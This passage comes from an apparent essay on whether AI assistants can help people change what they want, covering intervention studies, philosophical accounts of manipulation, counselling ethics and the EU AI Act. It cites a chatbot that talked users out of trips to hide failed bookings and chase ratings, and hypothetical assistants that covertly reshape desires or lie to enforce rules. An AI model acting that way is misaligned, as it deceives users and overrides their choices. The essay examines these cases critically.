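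Nearly all this evidence comes from in-person training, usually in weekly groups for about eight weeks. Many of these courses also used recordings for practice at home, but participants still had a teacher and a group. Only one of the 17 trials delivered the training through a device. Smokers in that trial practised daily for two weeks with recorded sessions on a handheld computer, while the control group did a sham meditation. We therefore can't assume that the pooled result applies to a meditation app, let alone a chatbot.

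Software doesn't always do worse than a person. Li and colleagues cite a trial in which, over eight months, a web-based course of cognitive behavioural therapy increased abstinence from alcohol more than the same kind of therapy from clinicians. This result may not hold for training in which a teacher's example matters more.

The mindfulness trials measured urges at the end of the course, mostly among people who had probably already stopped using the substance. Demina and colleagues also left out acceptance and commitment therapy, which uses mindfulness to help people act on their values. We therefore can't tell from their result whether someone who craves alcohol less has also come to value it less.

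There is less controlled evidence on Stoic exercises. In *The Effectiveness of a Stoicism-Based Educational Package on Psychological Distress and Self-Efficacy*, a randomised trial from 2026, researchers taught Stoic principles to dialysis patients through videos, podcasts and in-person discussions. A month later, the patients were less distressed than the control group, but they had not clearly gained confidence in their ability to cope. The trial can't separate the effect of the recordings from that of the teacher. Patients also knew they were receiving the training, which could have influenced their answers.

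*Can stoic training develop medical student empathy and resilience?* describes Stoic training delivered entirely online, through a guided diary that volunteers completed for 15 to 20 minutes a day over 12 days. The training was meant to build resilience and empathy, while the dialysis trial measured distress and confidence. Epictetus expected calm to follow from a change in what people thought was good, but a dialysis patient could feel less distressed because he enjoyed the company in the discussions, without any change in what he valued.

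### After the help stops

If training has changed what someone values, the change should outlast the training. Few of these studies could have detected that.

| Study | Last measurement | Was the help still in place? |
|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues, limits | 12 weeks after it began | Yes |
| Allcott and colleagues, bonus | 6 weeks after it ended | No |
| Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, one sec | End of the 4 weeks | Yes, until then |
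| Ali and colleagues, smoking chatbot | 1 week after one conversation | No |
| Li and colleagues, virtual therapist | 3 months after discharge | No |
| Demina and colleagues, mindfulness | End of the course | Yes, until then |

Where researchers kept measuring after the help ended, much of the benefit faded. Most of the bonus's effect on phone use was gone in six weeks, and the alcohol patients' cravings rose once they were home. Help that works only while it is in use can still be useful, as glasses are. A shopper who only wants to resist can leave the lock on her card for years, but if she wants the desire itself to weaken, she needs something that still works after the lock is removed.

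Most people in these studies had volunteered, and many had already decided to cut down. The results may therefore apply quite well to the shopper, who has decided the same. But people who install an app like one sec might have cut down anyway, and without a control group we can't tell how much the app helped.

None of these studies shows software producing the lasting change in what people value that Stoic and Buddhist teachers wanted, and most did not try to measure it. The closest evidence comes from comments by users of the app one sec. One user said they had largely broken their Reddit, Instagram and YouTube habits, and now read, meditated, walked and saw more of their friends. They said the change had lasted more than two months and felt fairly secure. Another had come to appreciate "how productive boredom can be". Both seem to have changed their minds about how to spend their time.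 But they were among 249 people who chose to answer a survey inside an app they were still using, and it is unclear how many others felt the same.

The teacher-led trials don't show such a change either. Monks and Stoic students trained for years, so an eight-week course may be too short to produce one, whether a person or software teaches it.

In a better test, researchers would recruit people who want to care less about shopping and randomly give half of them several months of training from an assistant. At least six months after removing the assistant, they could count purchases, show people boots they would once have craved, and ask how much they thought the boots would add to their lives. Based on Frankfurt's account of caring, they could also ask whether people would try to revive their interest in boots if it faded completely. They would need to check for depression, since depressed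 people may also buy less, crave less and say that nothing is worth having.

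## Where does support end and manipulation begin?

Suppose researchers built software that made people care less about shopping, even after they stopped using it. Whoever ran it could also use it on people who had never asked to change. A shopper would probably call it help if she had requested it, but would feel manipulated if she learned that a handbag company had paid for it, even if she ended up wanting the same things either way.

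Manipulation is wrongful influence on what someone believes, wants or does, but philosophers disagree about how to recognise it. A useful test case for their accounts is an app, paid for by the shopper, in which an AI voice leads her through twenty minutes of meditation every evening. The voice slows down, and her breathing slows with it. It mentions boots only after she is calm, so that over several weeks the thought of boots tempts her less. She chose the app to weaken her desire for boots and read about both techniques before she signed up, but she doesn't notice them while she is meditating, so part of the change happens outside her awareness.

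### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls especially influential. An influence is hidden if the person it affects isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Manipulators usually exert hidden influence by exploiting a weakness in how people decide, such as a bias or a passing mood.

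One of their examples is a woman who loves martinis but thinks she shouldn't drink tonight. If her friends parade martinis in front of her, they tempt her without manipulating her, because she knows what they are doing and can take it into account. Suppose other friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, and she decides not to drink. These friends have manipulated her, even though she did what she thought she should.

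The meditation guide passes this test if the description the shopper read was honest. She doesn't notice the voice slowing down, but she could easily become aware of it by recalling what she signed up for. She doesn't need to know the psychology in detail, just as smokers know roughly why a frightening picture is on a packet even if they can't explain how it affects them. Susser and colleagues say the case would be different if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the pictures so that smokers would drink instead. Similarly, the sessions would become manipulative if a handbag company secretly paid for the guide, even with the same wording.

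But people often notice manipulation, such as the nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions. If the guide sighed whenever the shopper skipped a session and told her it was disappointed, she would know what it was doing. Susser and colleagues would say that she had given in to a bad reason, or that the pressure had amounted to coercion. Their position is consistent, but it gives a developer no reason to worry about a guide that openly wears people down.

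Claire Benn and Seth Lazar think manipulation does not have to be hidden, and Ashton and Franklin agree. Benn and Lazar count it as manipulation to undermine someone's ability to choose among her options in ways that advance her goals. Many human weaknesses affect people just as much when they know about them. A guide that offered the shopper a lifetime subscription when she was half asleep would be exploiting her tiredness, even if it disclosed this on the screen.

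This account is harder to apply to an ordinary session. The guide helps the shopper pursue her goal of shopping less, but at 11:40 p.m. she also has the goal of buying boots, and the guide makes her less likely to pursue it. Somebody has to decide which goal counts before applying Benn and Lazar's test. Benn and Lazar also think manipulation is more serious when it is more likely to succeed and when it leads people to choose something much worse for them. By the first measure, an effective guide would need closer scrutiny than an advert for boots, which seldom changes any one person's mind.

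### Does it have to bypass reason or cause a mistake?

Some philosophers say that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Taken literally, this makes the guide a manipulator, because the slowing voice and the well-timed mention of boots work without the shopper deliberating. But the literal version leaves out nagging, since a person being nagged can still reason about how to make it stop. A looser version would count every influence that isn't an argument as manipulation, including smart clothes at a job interview. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds both versions inadequate as definitions.

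In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. For instance, a belief should be true and an emotion should suit the situation. On this account, the guide's effect on the shopper's state of mind matters more than whether she notices it. The guide would be manipulating her if it convinced her that her favourite boots came from a sweatshop when they didn't. If it only calmed a desire that had grown out of proportion, it would be bringing her closer to the ideal.

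However, someone has to decide how much desire for boots is proportionate. Noggle's version uses the influencer's own standard. Suppose a strict Stoic designed the guide and sincerely believed that clothes add nothing to a good life. He could remove all the shopper's pleasure in them without manipulating her, because he would think he was correcting her. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, use an objective standard. We would then need to know what boots are really worth, and Epictetus and the shopper's mother would disagree about that.

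In 2025 Noggle revised his account to say that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, including the mistake of giving in to pressure against one's better judgement. This covers the sighing guide if the shopper renews her subscription only to stop the sighing. Shlomo Cohen doubts that manipulative pressure always works this way. He also doubts that the badness of mistakes explains what is wrong with manipulation. Someone who misreads a timetable has made a mistake too, but she doesn't feel that anyone has violated her.

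The developer may not have intended any of these effects. An algorithm can test many versions of an app and keep whichever increases sales, and it may settle on tactics we would call manipulative in a person. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, offers a definition that doesn't require malice. On this view, a manipulator aims at some result and doesn't choose the means in order to reveal reasons to the other person. This fits the chatbot that learned to talk users out of a trip because admitting a failed booking earned it bad ratings. It may also fit the meditation guide, since a slow voice gives the shopper no reason to want fewer boots. The best defence of the guide is that the shopper agreed to the method beforehand and had reasons to do so.

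None of these accounts gives a satisfying answer in every case. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we don't need to agree on a definition of manipulation. We can instead identify the feature of an influence that worries us and ask whether it is a problem.

### When is a change of values legitimate?

Nora Ammann approaches the question from AI design. In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of online posts, she argues that AI systems can wrong people by causing illegitimate changes in their values or by obstructing legitimate ones. Her premises, which she also sets out in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, are that people's values can change, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect people's values.

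For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how a change came about, not on whether the new value is good. She compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel once fell asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love the music. They end up with the same taste, but only Daniel's change seems legitimate.

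Ammann's criterion is self-determination, which includes how far the person directs the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. In her third example, Finley becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system keeps playing videos about it. Finley didn't set out to change, and the company had its own reasons for showing the videos, but nobody forced Finley to watch. Ammann regards this as a mixed case.

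The meditation guide does well by this criterion because the shopper started the process and can stop at any session. But she can correct only the changes she notices, so the app should show her how her answers to questions about boots have changed since she began. If she finds that she has also stopped enjoying clothes with her mother, she can ask the guide to change course.

The second wrong, obstruction, is easier to overlook. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which a simple measure of something people care about narrows their attention until they stop noticing what the measure leaves out. Students who concentrate on their grades may lose interest in anything that grades don't capture. An app that scored the shopper by days without a purchase could similarly lead her to protect a forty-day streak without asking whether her evenings were any better.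 An assistant that suggested hobbies based on her past behaviour could also obstruct her, by recommending fashion blogs and never suggesting that she try drawing.

Self-determination is harder to apply when someone wants to give up the ability to stop. One reader of Ammann's posts compares some changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. A person might choose the crossing with full knowledge and be glad to reach the other side, but could not correct course in the middle. Another reader imagines Gandhi being offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him slightly more willing to murder. Each pill would make him more willing to take the next, so he might sensibly bind his future self to refuse. His future self would then object to a restriction he never accepted.

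Ammann acknowledges that the bridge example is appealing but keeps her criterion. She doubts that anyone can know what a wiser version of a person would approve of, or that there is only one such version. She accepts that her criterion will sometimes rule out a good change, because she fears that giving it up would lead to much worse outcomes.

This caution is reasonable for a technology that could change millions of people, but it doesn't settle what to do about voluntary binding. The shopper directs her own life both when she locks her bank card and when she decides at midnight that she wants it unlocked. Ammann's criterion protects both decisions. A designer can usually respect both by letting her bind herself for a limited time. With most ways of losing interest in boots, stopping halfway wouldn't hurt her.

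### Consent to a change in preferences

Ashton and Franklin suggest that if a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences, it could ask whether she was comfortable with the change before showing her the item. They compare this to film ratings, which warn people about violence or sex before they watch. A rating doesn't predict how a film will affect anyone, but it helps viewers avoid films that might affect them in ways they don't want.

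A useful warning for the shopper might read, "People who follow this plan often lose some interest in clothes generally." She could then agree, refuse or ask for a narrower plan. Asking about every item would be a nuisance, and users would soon agree without reading, as many do with cookie notices. It makes more sense to ask once about the whole plan, and again if its effects differ from the forecast.

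Ashton and Franklin recognise that a system could get round this by changing what users consent to. Suppose an assistant spends January showing the shopper articles in praise of owning little, without telling her why. By February she wishes she wanted fewer things. The assistant asks whether she would like help with that, and she says yes. She has consented to the help, but the assistant produced the wish that led her to consent. A shop could do the reverse by persuading her that people who resist their desires are joyless, then asking whether she would like more recommendations. Ashton and Franklin don't know how easy this would be and recommend studying it.

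Adding another level of consent doesn't help. The assistant could ask the shopper in December whether she consents to having her second-order desires changed in January, but it could have influenced that answer too. A designer can still make this kind of manipulation harder by asking for consent before any influence begins, recording the answer, and waiting between suggesting a change and starting it. The shopper could also talk to someone unconnected with the assistant. Ashton and Franklin describe manipulation as a change made without the person's permission, and these precautions help to show whether the permission was really hers.

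### Counsellors, spiritual directors and psychiatrists

People whose work is to change others have long faced these problems. In motivational interviewing, the method behind the chatbot for smokers, the counsellor listens for statements in favour of change, such as "I'd like to be able to run again," and reflects them back. The counsellor gives less attention to the reasons for carrying on. A client who thinks the counsellor is only listening may not realise that the counsellor is responding selectively.

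William Miller, who developed motivational interviewing, discussed its ethics in 1994. He and his co-author Stephen Rollnick later insisted that it doesn't trick people, because it relies on motives they already have. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because a smoker who is in two minds has motives on both sides, and the counsellor's attention can affect which grow stronger. A retailer's chatbot could use the same technique to draw out a shopper's own reasons for buying boots.

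Miller and Rollnick give a better answer by warning counsellors against steering clients when the counsellor has a personal stake in the outcome, especially if the counsellor also has power over the client. For decisions with no clearly better choice, such as whether to donate a kidney, a counsellor can stay neutral and explore both sides equally. A client who came for help with quitting cigarettes has already chosen that goal, but if a client came about insomnia, the counsellor should ask before turning the conversation to smoking.

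Ignatius of Loyola wrote the *Spiritual Exercises* as a manual for people who lead religious retreats. He tells them not to urge a retreatant towards poverty or a vow any more than towards the opposite. If the retreatant is full of fervour, the director should warn him against making a hasty promise. Similarly, a programme could avoid selling the shopper a year's subscription while she is enthusiastic after her first good week.

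The Catholic Church also tries to separate guidance from power. Its 1983 Code of Canon Law forbids superiors of religious orders to induce members to reveal their consciences to them. A superior decides where a monk lives and what work he does, and could misuse what he learned about the monk's temptations. The elders of the Egyptian desert were often both guide and superior. The modern rules haven't prevented every abuse, but by the same principle, a company whose software hears about the shopper's cravings should not also sell her boots.

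Psychiatry has the closest parallel to asking an assistant to refuse a later request. Some people with bipolar disorder make self-binding directives while well, asking clinicians to treat them during a future episode even if they object at the time. These directives are also called Ulysses contracts, after the hero of Homer's *Odyssey*, who tells his crew to tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens, and to ignore him if he begs for release. The Netherlands has allowed such directives by law since 2008.

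In a 2021 study, Tania Gergel and colleagues surveyed people with bipolar disorder in the United Kingdom. Of 565 respondents, 82 per cent endorsed the idea, most of them because their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. Those who rejected it had practical worries, such as who would decide when the directive applied, and some thought it would violate their rights.

This precedent only partly supports the shopper's arrangement. A self-binding directive normally takes effect when other people judge that the person has lost the capacity to make the decision. The shopper is tired and tempted at 11:40 p.m., but she can still decide whether to buy a pair of boots. The stakes also differ, because someone can lose a job, a marriage or their savings as a result of a manic episode. Her assistant can still borrow the psychiatric practice of writing down the terms in advance, including when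 the refusal applies, how long it lasts and how to cancel it.

### Six questions and four cases

The theories and these practices suggest six questions about any attempt to change what someone wants. Who chose the goal? Does the person know how the influencer is trying to change her desires? Can she challenge the reasons for the change? Can she stop? Can she undo the change? Who profits? It helps to ask these separately, because an influence can do well on five and still be objectionable on the sixth.

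| | Plan she requested | Same plan, begun unasked | Refusal she now wants lifted | Employer's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal? | The shopper | The assistant or its developer | The shopper, last Tuesday | The employer |
| Does she know the means? | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Can she challenge the reasons? | Yes | No, since she doesn't know there is a plan | Yes, but this may not end the refusal tonight | Yes, though the lessons leave out reasons to ask for more |
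| Can she stop? | At any time | Only by accident or by leaving the app | In the morning | Perhaps not without annoying her employer |
| Can she undo the change? | Probably, if she still wants to | Probably, if she finds out | Yes, though the sale may end | She can't recover years of lost pay |
| Who profits? | She does, and the developer earns a fee | It depends on the developer | She does | Mainly the employer |

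In the first case, the shopper asks for a plan to lose interest in shopping. The assistant hides sale emails, teaches her to question the thought that another pair would improve her life, and suggests that she spend her usual shopping evenings drawing. It explains each step, and she can skip any of them. This counts as support under nearly every account of manipulation. The weakest point is reversibility, because if the plan works, she won't want her interest back, and a button that restores it will give her little protection. The assistant should therefore ask at the start what she wants to keep. She might say that she still wants to enjoy clothes with her mother, and the assistant could check every few weeks whether she still does.

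In the second case, the assistant starts the same plan without telling her. It has noticed that she returns many purchases and often deletes the app, and has correctly inferred that she would like to shop less. A month later she is happier. On Susser and colleagues' account the assistant has manipulated her, and on Ammann's the change is illegitimate because she had no chance to direct it. On Noggle's account the assistant might not have manipulated her, since it has caused no false belief or inappropriate feeling. I think this is a fault in Noggle's account, because even though she is happier, she has lost the chance to decide what happens to one of her own desires.

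The developer could reply that every app influences its users, because something has to appear at the top of the screen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this kind of argument with the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door. Likewise, any order of items will affect the shopper, but this doesn't justify choosing one to secretly change her, and the assistant could have asked her in a single sentence.

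In the third case, the shopper told her assistant last Tuesday to refuse her boots after ten, and now wants it to stop refusing. An open refusal isn't manipulation, because it doesn't deceive her or exploit a weakness, and she can go to another shop. But the assistant could enforce her rule manipulatively, for example by pretending the boots had sold out or telling her she would be letting it down.

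The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a much more serious example of the same problem. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping her resolution. His action may be justified overall, and may even protect her autonomy, whereas a pair of boots is too minor a matter to justify such tactics. Still, it would have been better if he could have helped her without manipulation, which suggests that he did something wrong. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that Irving imposes an end on Tonya, even if it is her own, because he doesn't leave her free to choose whether to pursue it.

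Whether the assistant should keep refusing depends on what she agreed to. If she set the rule for two weeks and said that late-night requests should not cancel it, the assistant can keep refusing until morning. She can still cancel the rule at noon, when the craving is weaker, and at most she will have missed a sale. If she only said "say no" without giving terms, the assistant has less authority to resist her, and it should probably try no more than a reminder and a short delay. In either case, it should make an exception if she urgently needs the boots.

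The last case concerns the cleaner whose employer gave her a book on gratitude when she asked for higher pay. Suppose he now gives his whole staff an AI assistant that teaches contentment by helping them notice small pleasures, stop comparing themselves with others and worry less about money. The staff know that they are learning to be content, but not that he bought the assistant hoping fewer of them would ask for a rise.

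Everything the assistant teaches might be true, and Epictetus would agree with much of it. The problem is that the employer chose the goal and profits from it. He has a stake in what his staff want and power over them, the combination that Miller and Rollnick warn counsellors about. The assistant also leaves out what cleaners earn elsewhere. The philosopher Claudia Mills says a manipulator is interested in reasons as "causal levers" and not as justifications. The employer chose these lessons because they keep wages down, and would have chosen false ones if they had worked better. If the cleaner becomes satisfied with her pay, her employer will have helped to produce that contentment, which may be an adaptive preference.

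The effect on each person could be too small to notice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employer has 10,000 staff, and that each has a 27 per cent chance of asking for a rise with the assistant, compared with 30 per cent without it. About 300 fewer people will ask. If half of them would have received an extra £500 a year, the employer saves £75,000 a year. Benn and Lazar argue that critics of automated influence often concentrate on harm to individuals and miss its effect on the distribution of power. The staff would together have lost some bargaining power, even though no single cleaner could show that the assistant had cost her anything.

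The cleaner could still ask her own assistant to help her want less. That would be much closer to the plan the shopper requested, provided that her employer didn't pay for the assistant or see her conversations with it. The assistant should also be just as willing to help her write a request for higher pay.

### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI. Article 5(1)(a) covers what DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, summarises as "subliminal, purposefully manipulative, or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems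 that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again where this distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm.

The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that these bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and that authorities have to assess each case on its facts. The European Commission issued guidelines two days after the bans took effect. In *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), it describes them as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

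According to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Relevant factors include how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it builds up over time, whether the people affected can reverse it and how vulnerable they are. Subliminal techniques include images flashed too quickly to notice and sounds too quiet to hear consciously.

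The guidelines also recognise lawful persuasion. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the bans apply to an AI system only if it distorts behaviour beyond such persuasion. Arthur Cox cites personalised recommendations based on transparent algorithms as an example of what remains lawful. An AI system may appeal to people's emotions as well as their reason, as long as it is open about its aims and leaves them able to judge for themselves.

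According to a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, the bans should not affect lawful psychological treatment that meets medical standards, such as the patient's explicit consent. The Commission's guidelines go further and give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up habits such as smoking. Quitting may be unpleasant, but the Commission does not consider this significant harm, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit lasts. The shopper's meditation guide would be lawful under Article 5 for much the same reason, even though she does not notice part of its influence.

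The EU has since amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, but the rules on manipulation remain in place. The amendment postponed many of the duties for high-risk AI systems but, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, rolled back nothing already in force. It also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026, the date given earlier in Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026).

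Because the Act requires harm, it is narrower than any of the philosophical accounts. The plan that the assistant began without asking is probably lawful under Article 5, even if it was secret, because the shopper ends up with more money and quieter evenings. Data protection or consumer law might still apply. If a developer used the same method to make her buy things she couldn't afford, the financial harm could bring it within the ban.

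The employer's assistant is harder to classify. A cleaner on low pay might count as vulnerable because of her economic situation, and small losses of income could add up to significant harm over several years. But she would have to show that the lessons had distorted her behaviour, and her employer would call them lawful persuasion. A separate ban would be easier to apply if the assistant also monitored her voice or face for signs of discontent. Foo (2025) reports in *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*, for Reuters, that employers may not use AI to track their staff's emotions. The Act makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but these do not cover finding out who is about to ask for a rise.
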